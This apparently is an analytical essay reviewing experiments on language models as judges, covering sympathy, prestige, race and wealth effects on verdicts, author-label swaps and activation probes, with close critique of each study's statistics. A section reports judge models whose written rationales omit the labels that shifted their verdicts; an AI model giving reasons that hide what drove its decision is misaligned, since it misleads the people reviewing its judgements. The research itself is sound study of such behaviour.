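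*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports a preregistered experiment in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The published abstract lists three factors: the state where the court sat (Wyoming or South Dakota); where the accident happened and where both parties lived (Kansas or Nebraska); and which party was sympathetic. Each factor had two settings, which makes eight versions of the case, with seven or eight judges for each.

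The judges had to choose which state's law governed the claim. Wyoming uses a rule called *lex loci delicti*, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Suppose the cars collide in Kansas and both drivers live in Nebraska. A Wyoming court should apply Kansas law, while a South Dakota court has good reason to apply Nebraska law, because the judgment affects two Nebraska residents.

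Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. They were more confident about the advantage of rules in their 2021 draft, which also reports that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a blog, they add that judges favoured plaintiffs somewhat under both the rule and the standard. Judges who should have applied the standard also tended to decide as the accident-location rule would require.

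They found no evidence that judges favoured the sympathetic party. The claim that human judges respond to sympathy and the machine does not therefore depends on the war crimes appeal for its human evidence. The results may differ because an accused war criminal provokes stronger feelings than a motorist. The earlier study may also have overstated the effect, as small studies that find a significant effect tend to do.

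In their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the car accident case to newer models. According to passages quoted by commenters on the forum Hacker News, GPT-5 "makes no errors at all", and both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every condition, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models did not, since Posner and Saran mention departures by "judges and some LLMs". They take this difference between models as a sign that models are becoming more formalist as they develop. The judges made errors under both the rule and the standard. They followed the law more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

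| Who decided | Case | Did the law matter? | Did sympathy matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 or 32 federal judges | War crimes | Not detectably | Yes |
| 91 law students | War crimes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | War crimes | Yes | No |
| 61 federal judges | Car accident | Weak evidence at best | No evidence |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Car accident | Yes, without exception | No |

### What counts as an error

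Posner and Saran, following Klerman and Spamann, define an error as a departure from the law. They warn that when the law is a standard, a departure is not necessarily lawless, because the judge may be using the discretion the standard allows. If so, part of the gap between the models and the judges reflects different uses of that discretion.

If the parties live in the other state, a judge who always applies the law of the place of the accident will be right in every Wyoming case and wrong, by this definition, in every South Dakota case. He scores 50% without favouring anybody. The habit that Klerman and Spamann noticed could therefore produce many of the recorded errors. A South Dakota court may weigh the place of the accident among other connections, so a judge could argue that it is decisive. But he might also reach the same result by applying a familiar rule to a question that calls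 for a standard, and we can't tell from the verdict alone which happened.

If judges had been using their discretion to do justice to the parties as people, the sympathetic party should have done better, but there was no sign of this. Their tendency to favour plaintiffs may reflect a view about compensating injured people, so discretion is a plausible defence of some errors under the standard. However, they also favoured plaintiffs under the rule, where judges have no comparable discretion, which makes discretion a poor defence of errors there.

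The models' perfect score under the standard is open to question for a different reason. A standard exists partly to deal with cases in which the obvious reading gives a bad result. The experiment contains no such case, so a model that always gave the obvious reading would score 100%. Researchers could test this by adding a version in which both drivers keep a house in Nebraska but have worked in Kansas for years and insured their cars there. If the model still applied Nebraska law with complete confidence, that would suggest it was treating the standard as a rule about home addresses.

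A Hacker News commenter objected that federal judges rarely do this kind of technical work themselves, because their clerks prepare memos on it. The objection has little bearing on whether a model follows the law, but it matters when judging whether a model would outperform a court, since a court has clerks, opposing lawyers and usually more than 50 minutes.

### Why the missing sympathy effect may not generalise

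An invariance test has little power when the law already settles the verdict. Suppose an unsympathetic defendant triples the odds that a judge model upholds a conviction. In an evenly balanced appeal, that raises the probability from 50% to 75%. If precedent has already brought the probability to 98%, the same tripling raises it only to about 99.3%, and a researcher would need thousands of runs to detect the difference.

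GPT-5 made no errors in any version of the car accident case, so its answer did not depend on which party was sympathetic. But this might have been because the legal question was easy for it. The war crimes appeal is a better test in principle, because a weak precedent should leave room for doubt. GPT-4o responded strongly to the weak precedent, which could mean that little doubt remained. It is also unclear whether a judge who gives a weak precedent so much force follows the law more accurately than one who gives it almost none.

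More runs on these two cases would not show how the models treat other disputes. The human samples are at least more varied, because the 61 judges have different careers and opinions, whereas the 61 runs of GPT-5 all come from one model.

The models' training data may also include material about these cases. Memory of the tribunal's actual ruling would push all four versions of the appeal in the same direction, so it would largely cancel out in a comparison between versions, unless it pushed the verdict close to 0 or 100%. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse rely on this reasoning in *The Judicial Mind of Large Language Models*, where they ask models to predict 13 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. Their main analysis uses GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose training data predate the rulings. For newer models, which may have been trained on material about the rulings, they interpret the differences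 between experimental conditions and not the raw accuracy. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, argues similarly for comparing conditions when researchers rerun published legal experiments on language models.

That defence fails if the model's training data included the experiment. A paper on the car accident has to explain which state's law is correct in each version, and a model that had memorised the explanation could score perfectly without reasoning through the cases. Memory is a less likely explanation for the absence of a sympathy effect in GPT-4o, because the study published in 2016 found that judges do respond to the defendant's character. New cases with the same structure, written after the model's training ended, would control for both possibilities.

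The most serious limit is that the sympathetic facts were obvious. GPT-4o identified them and gave the textbook reason for ignoring them. It could have learned that response from legal writing, which often says that a court must not decide out of pity. But a model can't reject a cue this way unless it recognises the cue, and lawyers who want a judge's sympathy seldom ask for it openly. They may instead evoke it through the order of the facts or the choice of a verb.

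The role a prompt assigns may also matter. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports experiments in which models played jurors with assigned profiles and considered controversial criminal cases that included emotional statements by defendants. Early impressions persisted, the statements could help or harm the defendant, and the jurors' ideology and affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. Some of this influence is expected, because a model told to play a person with certain opinions should let those opinions show. But the experiments rule out any general claim that language models are indifferent to a defendant's emotional appeal. Researchers have to test separately for the effects of other personal details, such as a victim's virtue or a person's prestige.

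### Whether a judge should be a formalist

Engel and colleagues describe formalism as the theory that the facts, the applicable law, precedent and deliberation fully explain judicial decisions. Legal realists reply that doctrine is too malleable to determine most outcomes, and that judges often use it to justify decisions they reached on other grounds. Both theories are about how judges actually behave, but Posner and Saran's results turned them into a dispute about how an artificial judge should behave.

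Posner argues that formalism may be a weakness. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students apply the law rigidly too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" His argument depends on the assumption that experienced judges are better at judging than students. On that assumption, the judges' departures from the strict law, which students do not make, are part of what judges learn from experience.

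The assumption is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Judges may be better than students at assessing witnesses, managing a trial or foreseeing the effects of a ruling, and still be worse at ignoring their feelings about a defendant. Neither experiment links the sympathy effect to any skill. Judges' oaths also require them to put aside their feelings towards litigants, as *Heart Versus Head* (2015) notes. Kieffaber (2025) defends formalist AI judges as predictable, which matters to people who have to arrange their affairs before any dispute arises.

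The judges in the war crimes appeal said nothing about the defendant, which is another problem for Posner. If leniency towards a sympathetic man was wise, a judge could have defended it in writing, and the prosecution could have answered on a further appeal.

Posner replies with what he calls the "paradox of the official story". Published opinions give the legal justification for a decision and often omit what moved the judge. Models learn from those opinions, so they may write like judges without having the practical judgement that the opinions leave out. On this view, a court staffed by such models would apply the law literally, when the legal system has only ever worked because people did not take it entirely literally.

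The force of the reply depends on what the formalist judge ignores. The likability of a war criminal has no bearing on a point of law, and a model that disregards it has passed an invariance test. The builder's reliance on the telephone call, by contrast, makes a strict application of clause 8 seem unfair, and many legal systems have doctrines that let a court consider such reliance. A judge who ignored it in the name of formalism would get the law wrong. Katz and Zamir's finding is therefore more troubling than Posner and Saran's. In Katz and Zamir's study, when a rule conflicted with the justice of the particular case, people balanced the two, while the models applied whichever one the instructions named.

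Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, raises an objection that can't be answered by counting verdicts. He argues that even if an AI system accurately predicts what a good judge would decide, its answer comes from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. On this view, a litigant is entitled to a decision made for reasons, and a correct guess is not one. Posner similarly doubts that the reasons a model writes produced its decision. The same doubt applies to the federal judges, whose written reasons left out the factor most strongly associated with their votes. A factorial experiment can expose a mismatch between the reasons a person or model gives and the factors that affected the decision, but it can't show what reasoning, if any, produced verdicts that varied with the law.

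Consistency is the models' least disputed advantage, and Katz and Zamir found far less variation in the models' decisions than in people's. But when human judges disagree in a hard case, litigants get different answers, and the conflict gives a higher court a reason to settle the point. If every court used the same model, they might all adopt the same mistaken reading of the law, and the mistake could go unnoticed because no court had disagreed.

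## Changing who the parties and witnesses are

The sympathetic facts in the war crimes appeal were obvious, and GPT-4o could name them and set them aside. A defendant's job, race or savings usually takes up only a few neutral words in a file. Researchers test the effect of such details with matched vignettes, which are versions of one short case that differ only in one attribute of a person or company. They send each version to the judge model in a separate conversation so that it cannot compare them. Because the conduct is the same in every version, any difference in verdicts beyond the noise floor is due to the changed attribute.

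The difference may still be justified. The word "doctor" suggests prestige, but it also implies a duty to patients, which a court may have good reason to consider.

### Prestige in three cases

Liu tested the effect of prestige on five models in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), using three main cases. In a discrimination suit, the employer was either an ordinary or a prestigious company, and the models decided whether it was guilty and how much it should pay. In an embezzlement case, either a doctor or a receptionist stole from patients, and the models chose a prison sentence. In a capital case, an expert from either Yale or Ohio State testified that the defendant was mentally fit to stand trial, and the models rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10.

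Liu ran each version ten times per model and published the averages. The differences in the table are recalculated from those averages because the paper's text doesn't always match them. For example, the text gives the lowest damages ratio as 1.46.

| Model | Damages, prestigious company ÷ ordinary | Sentence, doctor − receptionist | Death-sentence rating, Ohio State − Yale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 1.98 | +1.9 months | 0.3 |
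| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 1.57 | −0.6 months | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.11 | +12.7 months | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.02 | No valid answer | No valid answer |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.07 | −3.2 months | 0.1 |
| Human benchmark | 3 | +8 months | 1.5 |

All five models awarded more against the prestigious company than against the ordinary one. Gemini's ratio of 3.07 matches the human one, but a single run accounts for much of it. Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The $325 million award must have been against the prestigious company, because the ten awards against the ordinary company averaged $24.3 million, or $243 million in total. Without that run, Gemini's ratio falls to about 1.9, so medians would have been a safer summary than averages.

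The human ratio of 3 comes from real lawsuits, where prestigious and ordinary employers also differ in size, pay and conduct, so it doesn't measure the effect of prestige alone. A model with a ratio of 2 is therefore not necessarily less biased than a jury.

In the embezzlement case, the models' ratings did not all shift in the same direction. In the capital case, all four models that answered gave lower ratings when the expert came from Yale, but the gaps are small. Individual ratings ranged from 3 to 9. If their standard deviation was 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference between two averages of ten ratings would be about 0.7, which is larger than any of the gaps. Liu publishes no standard errors or significance tests.

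The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. Liu expected a convincing expert to make an insanity verdict more likely and a death sentence less likely. But this expert testified that the defendant was fit for trial, which if anything helps the prosecution. Fitness for trial also concerns the defendant's present condition, whereas an insanity defence concerns his condition at the time of the crime. So a lower rating with the Yale expert is not clear evidence that the models trusted Yale more.

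Refusals can also distort the comparison between versions. Liu tried each version up to 30 times to get ten usable answers, and averaged only those. If a model refuses one version more often than the other, the average for that version leaves out more of its responses.

The refusals were worst in an experiment on victims. Liu first described a student, Lucia, who lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The models rated Lucia's moral character on a nine-point scale. They rated her 0.5 to 1.9 points higher when the iPad was broken, compared with 0.5 points higher in the human study, although the damage reveals nothing about her character. Liu then described a sexual assault on a woman who either had not consented at all or had consented to intimacy and then wished to stop. Three of the five models never gave a usable answer to the version without any consent. The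 two ChatGPT models gave the woman the maximum rating of 9.0 in both versions. Liu's finding that models do not penalise a victim for earlier consent therefore rests on two models, whose ratings could not have been higher for either woman.

### When an attribute is partly relevant in law

A higher award against a prestigious company can have a legal basis. Prestigious companies tend to be richer, and many American courts let a jury consider the defendant's wealth when it sets punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Federal caps on some damages for employment discrimination also rise with the employer's number of employees. Awards for lost earnings depend on salary, which may be higher at a prestigious company.

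None of this bears on whether the company discriminated. A better vignette would separate the decisions on liability, lost pay and punitive damages, and give both companies the same revenue, workforce and salaries. Any remaining gap would be much easier to attribute to reputation.

The doctor raises a similar difficulty. Many sentencing systems treat abuse of a position of trust as a reason for a longer sentence, and patients usually trust a doctor with more than they trust a receptionist with. DeepSeek, which gave the doctor about an extra year, may have been the only model to respond to the merits. The nearly equal sentences from ChatGPT 5 Thinking may be a failure of sensitivity. Two more versions would help to decide, in which the doctor or the receptionist steals from a neighbour who knows nothing about the thief's job. Let G be the doctor's sentence minus the receptionist's:

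Prestige effect = G(neighbour)

Trust effect = G(patients) − G(neighbour)

Suppose G is 13 months when the victims are patients and 2 months when the victim is a neighbour. Prestige would then account for 2 of the 13 months and breach of trust for the other 11. The trust effect is an interaction, like the one between precedent and sympathy in a factorial experiment.

An expert's university has a weaker claim to being relevant. Like the engineer's reputation in the builder's dispute, it matters only as far as the court has to take the expert's judgement on trust.

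### Twenty-four versions of a sexual assault trial

A defendant's race has no comparable legal relevance to whether he committed an assault. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of race by repeating a mock-jury experiment by Fraser and colleagues (2023) with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of people. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Three models read versions of an eight-page trial transcript. The defendant was Black or White, and a dentist or a landscaper. Either one or five people accused him, and the report came 5, 20 or 35 years after the alleged assault. Each model gave 32 verdicts on each of the 24 versions, for a total of 2,304.

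| Change in the transcript | Odds ratio for a guilty verdict | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| White defendant instead of Black | 1.58 | 1.29 to 1.93 |
| Dentist instead of landscaper | 1.25 | 1.02 to 1.53 |
| Five accusers instead of one | 18.16 | 12.92 to 25.93 |
| Report after 5 years instead of 35 | 1.60 | 1.25 to 2.05 |

The odds ratio is the number by which the odds of a guilty verdict are multiplied. The models convicted in only 21% of trials, while the human jurors convicted in 49%. At the models' rate, the race effect changes the conviction rate by roughly 6 percentage points and the status effect changes it by about 3. The human jurors were also harsher on White defendants and on those with several accusers, but status and delay had no robust effect on them. All the transcripts describe the same trial, so the narrow intervals are weak evidence of how the models would treat other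 defendants.

Five independent accusers are better evidence than one, because five separate false accusations are less likely than one, so Sun and colleagues go too far when they call it a logical fallacy to infer guilt from the other allegations. Courts often restrict such evidence because jurors may give it too much weight, so the models may have overreacted, but some reaction is reasonable. Some reaction to delay is reasonable too, since memories fade. Race and occupation are the invariance tests in this experiment, provided that the alleged assault had nothing to do with the defendant's work.

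Claude's results show why a model needs both kinds of test. Sun and colleagues found no significant effect of race on its ratings of guilt. But those ratings stayed close to 62 out of 100 whatever the transcript contained, with a standard deviation of 2.7, and they hardly changed when four more people accused the defendant. Claude also almost never convicted, with odds of conviction about 1 or 2% of o1's.

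In a separate test, the models compared two transcripts side by side and picked the defendant more likely to be guilty. o1 showed no racial preference and always picked the landscaper over the dentist. When the models judged one transcript at a time, they convicted the dentist slightly more often. A developer who used only direct comparisons would have missed the race effect and got the direction of the status effect wrong.

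Before each verdict, the models also answered nine questions, including how worried they were about appearing racist. These questions may have drawn attention to race, but they cannot fully explain the harsher treatment of White defendants, because GPT-4o and Claude also showed it in a pilot study without the questions.

### Thousands of Chinese criminal cases

In *JUDICIOUS*, Dai and Lin (2025) added a description of the defendant's age, gender, sexual orientation, wealth or looks to each of 550 Chinese criminal cases, and asked six models to name the charge. The cases covered 11 charges. Of the 550, 55 were real, and language models wrote the rest. The six models tested, which include ChatGLM3 and a Chinese version of Llama 2, are small and from an earlier generation, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

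This is a clean invariance test because the models are asked for the charge, which shouldn't change with the description. Poverty might be a reason to shorten a thief's sentence, but it doesn't change the charge from theft to fraud. Dai and Lin compared the share of correct charges with and without each description. With one exception, the difference was no more than 4 percentage points. Some of that probably came from adding any text at all, since Llama 2's accuracy rose whether the defendant was described as poor (2.1 points), rich (3.6) or having an average income (4.0).

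The exception was Lawyer-LLaMA, a model specialised for legal work, whose accuracy fell by 57 points when the description said that the defendant was pretty. Dai and Lin also calculated a bias score, on which higher values are supposed to mean leniency:

Score = (lighter charges + unusable answers − more serious charges) / all answers

Lawyer-LLaMA scored 0.96 for defendants described as pretty, compared with about 0.2 for most other descriptions. The formula counts an unusable answer as a lenient one, so the high score could mean either that the model was extremely lenient towards attractive people or that the description stopped it from answering properly. The second explanation is more likely, since no other model reacted this way.

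Dai and Lin also conclude from negative scores that most of the models became harsher when a case described the defendant. But they give no score for the original cases, so those models may have been equally harsh without the descriptions.

In a much larger test, *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to give sentences in months. They varied 65 attributes of the defendants, victims, lawyers, judges and proceedings in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, which produced 177,100 versions. The models were released between January 2024 and January 2025, and most were small or medium-sized.

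Their design deals directly with attributes that are partly relevant in law. When they varied a defendant's occupation, they left out crimes that officials commit through their office, such as taking bribes. When they varied age, they left out defendants under 18 or over 75, whom Chinese law treats differently. They then estimated the effect of each attribute with a regression:

ln(sentence + 1) = α × attribute + a term for each judgment + error

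The regression includes a term for each judgment, so it compares versions of the same case. An α of 0.10 means a sentence about 10.5% longer.

At temperature zero, changing an attribute changed the sentence in 7.5% to 59% of cases, depending on the model, with a median of 17%. This flip rate counts even a one-month change, and Hu and colleagues do not subtract a baseline for random variation. Their regressions are better evidence of bias. They made 96 comparisons for each model, and about ten of these should be significant at the 10% level by chance. Each model had between 12 and 39 significant comparisons, and in 14 of the 15 models the number was too high to be chance.

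The individual effects were mostly modest, and their direction often depended on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave women sentences about 11% longer than men's, or about seven months more on a five-year term, while Qwen2.5 72B gave women sentences about 4% shorter. In Hu and colleagues' detailed results, six of the nine significant coefficients for female defendants are positive, meaning longer sentences, although they write that the models generally treated women more leniently when gender mattered.

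Wealth had a more consistent effect. A defendant with no savings usually got a shorter sentence than one with a million yuan. Mistral NeMo made the poorer defendant's sentence about 12% shorter and GLM-4 made it about 5% shorter, although LFM 7B made it about 8% longer. The prestigious company, the dentist and most of these wealthy defendants did worse than their counterparts, even though Liu's term for the influence of prestige, "halo effect", suggests an advantage. The cases and models differ too much to establish a general rule, but the results don't support the common fear that judge models will simply favour people of high status.

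Sentences were also up to 10% longer when the file named a higher court. Higher courts generally hear more serious cases, so a model trained on real judgments may predict longer sentences there. The court's level would be useful information if the facts were unknown, but here the model already has them.

Some of the edits were too artificial to reveal much about real courts. LFM 7B cut sentences by about 40% when the file stated that the judge had no savings. Real judgments do not mention a judge's savings, and the model may have reacted to how strange that detail was.

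Hu and colleagues found more bias in the models whose sentences were closer to those of the real courts, and suggest that a model learns the courts' prejudices along with their practice. Noise could also explain this, because a model that picks sentences erratically will be less accurate and will produce fewer statistically significant effects, even if its underlying biases are just as large. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found fewer significant effects when they raised the temperature to 1. Counting significant attributes is therefore a poor way to rank models by fairness. The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, which would disqualify them as judges even if they treated everyone alike.

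### Newer models and hidden attributes

Language models were still sensitive to names and race in experiments from February 2026. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) includes 300 vignettes built from the charges, ages and criminal records of real American defendants, 200 of which swap the defendant's name or race. GPT-5.2's verdicts flipped more often on these than the pooled verdicts of 11 models did on invented criminal cases. The paper suggests that invented cases understate bias, but the comparison also changes the models, and GPT-5.2 may simply be less stable than the average of the 11.

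Researchers can also compare a model's responses to a file that mentions race and gender with its responses to one that leaves them out. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), adding this information shifted GPT-4.1's responses by an average of 3.85 logits and those of Qwen2.5-7B by 1.34. A logit is a unit of log odds. A shift of 3.85 would raise a 50% probability to 98%, but it might not change an answer that was already close to certain. These averages ignore direction, so they do not measure how much the models favoured any group. In separate regressions, both models responded more positively to some groups than to others.

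A court could use the same idea as a safeguard by removing race and gender from a file before the model reads it, but the remaining text may still reveal them. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which models were more likely to convict defendants who spoke African American English, even though the text didn't mention race. That bias is the opposite of the one in the sexual assault trial, so a model can be harsher on White defendants when the file states their race but harsher on Black defendants when only their speech suggests it.

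Removing an attribute is also unsuitable when the attribute is partly relevant. If a clerk replaces "the doctor" with "the defendant", the text no longer shows the breach of trust. The clerk would have to drop the title but keep the relevant fact, for example by writing that the patients had trusted the defendant with their medical care.

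## Labelling the author of an argument, and whether the model mentions the label

A court that hides a defendant's title from a judge model could also hide who wrote each side's argument. Whether the court should do this depends on how much the author's identity affects the verdict, which researchers measure by swapping the author labels.

As in the example of the barrister and the law student, the judge model compares the same two answers twice, in separate conversations. The first time, one answer is labelled as an expert's and the other as a layperson's. The second time, the researcher swaps the labels but keeps the answers in the same order. If the model picks a different answer the second time, it has picked the answer with the same label both times, either the expert's or the layperson's.

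The answers stay in the same order when the labels are swapped, so a mild preference for the first answer affects both rounds equally and cancels out. But if a model always picks the first answer, the test can't detect any effect of the labels. The swap also can't show whether the expert label helped one answer or the layperson label hurt the other. The researcher needs a third round without labels to find that out.

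### Six kinds of label

Marioriyad and colleagues ran label swaps on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B, which newer models have since replaced. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. A sentence after the two texts labelled each one, for example "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." The labels gave the text's source or date, or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

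Their main measure is the verdict shift rate, which the text of the paper defines as a flip rate but the table captions describe as a net shift:

Verdict shift rate = share of pairs where the first text wins with label X − share where it wins with label Y

The second text always carries the other label. Some published values are negative, and a share of changed verdicts can't be negative, so the figures must be net shifts. A value of 30 therefore means at least 30% of verdicts changed.

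The next table gives the net shifts for the creative-writing pairs, in percentage points. The columns of figures show, in order, the advantage of the label "human" over "language model", of "educated" over "uneducated", and of a 2025 date over a 1950 date.

| Judge model | Human over model | Educated over uneducated | 2025 over 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 19 | 9 |
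| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 35 | 31 |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 74 | 29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 65 | 71 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 46 | 14 |

Some of these effects are very large. Claude 3 Haiku changed its choice of story in at least 71 of 100 pairs when the dates were swapped. With only 100 pairs, the smaller figures are much less certain. Even a net shift of 30 points has a margin of error of at least 9 points either way.

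On the factual pairs, GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama preferred the human label to the model label by only 6 or 7 points. The dates had a larger effect, with net shifts of 30 points for GPT-4o and 37 for Llama. Llama also favoured educated authors by 36 points. Gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction on either set.

Marioriyad and colleagues rank the source labels in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. The evidence for ranking "human" above "language model" and "unknown" is reasonable. GPT-4o and Gemini, for which they published all three comparisons among these labels, preferred "human" to "unknown" by 6 to 14 points and "human" to "language model" by 6 to 16. But the two models preferred "language model" to "unknown" by only 2 to 4 points. A net shift of 4 on 100 pairs can't be statistically significant by itself, because the p-value would be 0.125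 even if only four verdicts changed and all went the same way.

The expert label's top ranking depends on a single result. On the factual pairs, GPT-4o preferred the expert label to the unknown label by 18 points, and the human label to the unknown label by 7. Marioriyad and colleagues report no direct comparison between the expert and human labels.

### How often the model mentions the label

The judge models also had to give a brief reason for each choice. Marioriyad and colleagues define the cue acknowledgement rate as the share of these reasons that explicitly refer to the label, averaged over the two rounds. The rate was usually at or near zero. It never exceeded 2% for source labels, and no model mentioned the author's age in its reasons on the creative pairs.

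A low acknowledgement rate isn't always a fault. If exchanging the labels changes 6 verdicts in 100, the model needn't mention them in the other 94. If a model mentioned the label exactly when exchanging it would change the verdict, its acknowledgement rate would equal its flip rate, and so be at least as high as its net shift. By this standard, failing to mention source labels on the factual pairs is a minor omission, since the net shifts there were mostly 6 or 7 points. Claude 3 Haiku's failure to mention dates on the creative pairs is serious, because its acknowledgement rate should have been at least 71% and was zero.

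Gemma and Qwen3 were exceptions. On the factual pairs, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%, yet their verdicts shifted towards the newer answer by 37 and 32 points. They also mentioned education in 58% and 76% of their reasons on these pairs. On the creative pairs, Gemma never mentioned the date and Qwen3 mentioned it in only 5% of its reasons, although their verdicts shifted almost as much as on the factual pairs.

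A model that mentions a label may not have relied on it. On the factual pairs, Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 46%, but their net shifts were only 0 and −3 points respectively. The models may have mentioned ethnicity without using it, or they may have used it to favour Black authors in some pairs and White authors in others. Only the flip rate could distinguish these two explanations, and Marioriyad and colleagues don't report it.

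In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, the prompt for the factual pairs asked the models to consider correctness and clarity and to explain their choice briefly, so they wrote about those two criteria. That is a simpler explanation for leaving out the labels than the concealment the title suggests. Either way, someone checking the verdicts could not tell from the reasons that the labels had changed the outcome.

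### Testing the rationale by changing the label

A label can change a model's rationale (its written reasons) even when the rationale doesn't mention the label. For example, a model might call the same answer "rigorous" when it is labelled as an expert's and "wordy" when it is labelled as a layperson's. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) test for this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* by changing only the labels and comparing both the verdicts and the rationales.

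Most of their tests used two summaries of the same document by the same language model, so neither was usually better. When two people checked 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. The judges were five small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each saw the pairs under five conditions:

- In the blind condition, the summaries had no labels.
- In the true-label condition, one label named a language model as the author and the other named older summarising software.
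- In the flip condition, the labels were the wrong way round.
- In the placebo condition, the labels looked credible but carried no information.
- In the reveal-after condition, the judge gave a verdict with the wrong labels, then learned the right ones and could revise it.

The table covers the first four conditions, with a simple prompt that asked for a verdict and a short explanation. Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 comparisons in which the judge preferred the first summary.

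| Judge model | Blind | True labels | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 86 | 76 | 68 |
| Mistral 7B | 55 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46 | 75 | 75 | 23 |
| Zephyr 7B | 51 | 100 | 100 | 92 |

These judges seem to have reacted mainly to the presence of labels and much less to their meaning. Without labels, the verdicts were close to an even split. The true labels, which attributed the first summary to a language model, raised its share by 29 to 49 points. When the labels were flipped, the first summary still won at least 75% of comparisons, whereas a strong preference for work attributed to a language model should have made it lose most of them. The net shift between the true and flipped labels was only 0 to 20 points.

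That conclusion is tentative because Tapwal and colleagues describe the flip condition inconsistently. Their definition counts a win for the second summary as following the label, while a table caption counts a win for the first. The inconsistency doesn't affect the placebo result, in which labels with no information moved every judge by at least 21 points and moved Qwen2.5 in the opposite direction from the rest.

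In the reveal-after condition, the judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts after learning the right labels. Tapwal and colleagues attribute this to the labels, but the judges may have changed their verdicts because they were told that the earlier information was wrong, whatever the new labels were. When Mistral saw only one set of labels, it preferred the first summary in every comparison, whichever set it saw, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts after the reveal.

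For the rationales, Tapwal and colleagues looked only at comparisons in which the verdict stayed the same with and without the wrong labels. They converted each rationale into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured the distance between the two versions:

Distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The researchers report average distances of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their reasons. But by this formula, those distances correspond to cosine similarities of about −0.5 to −0.6. Negative similarities are hard to believe, because two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be similar, so the figures may come from a different calculation.

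Even with better figures, the test could catch only a rationale that changes with an irrelevant label. A model that gave the same stock reasons every time would pass, so Tapwal and colleagues call this kind of stability necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. To find out whether the reasons produced the verdict, a researcher would have to edit the reasons and check whether the verdict changes. For example, the researcher could change a note that the first summary "omits the main finding" to say that the summary includes it.

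Their proposed remedy, based on a similar idea, has the judge first write notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with supporting quotations and no verdict, then score the summaries from those notes alone. This way, the judges called 82 to 94% of the blind pairs ties, and adding labels barely changed their verdicts. Merely telling the judges to consider the four criteria did not have this effect, and often left them more sensitive to labels than the simple prompt did.

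Ties were the right answer for most of these pairs, but a judge that called everything a tie would do equally well. Tapwal and colleagues also ran comparisons in which one summary was clearly better. They don't say which prompt the judges used in those comparisons, so it is unclear whether the note-taking judges can still recognise a better summary, which is the sensitivity test the remedy needs to pass.

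### Prestige and authority cues inside the model

Researchers can also look for a cue's effect inside the model, without relying on its written reasons. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded judge models' activations while the models scored answers with and without seven kinds of cue.

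Two of the cues resemble an expert label, although neither describes a human expert. The "prestige" cue puts "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" before the answer, as if a strong or weak language model had written it. The "authority" cue either adds an academic-looking citation or marks the answer with "[citation needed]" and a note that no source supports its claims. The rest of the answer stays the same.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 4,500 answers from 1 to 10, with an average of 5.84 before any cue was added. Favourable cues barely changed the average, which was 5.85 with prestige cues and 5.86 with authority cues. Unfavourable cues lowered it to 5.46 for prestige and 5.05 for authority. The missing-citation marks lowered scores by 1.25 points on questions about medical research but only 0.32 on puzzles about social reasoning. All seven judge models that Xu and colleagues tested generally responded more to unfavourable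 cues than to favourable ones, and the difference was smallest in GPT-4.1.

For three of the models, Xu and colleagues then compared the activations for the same answer with and without a cue. The differences lay mostly along a few directions for each type of cue. To test whether these directions affect the score, they changed the activations at one layer while the model was working:

h′ = h + αv

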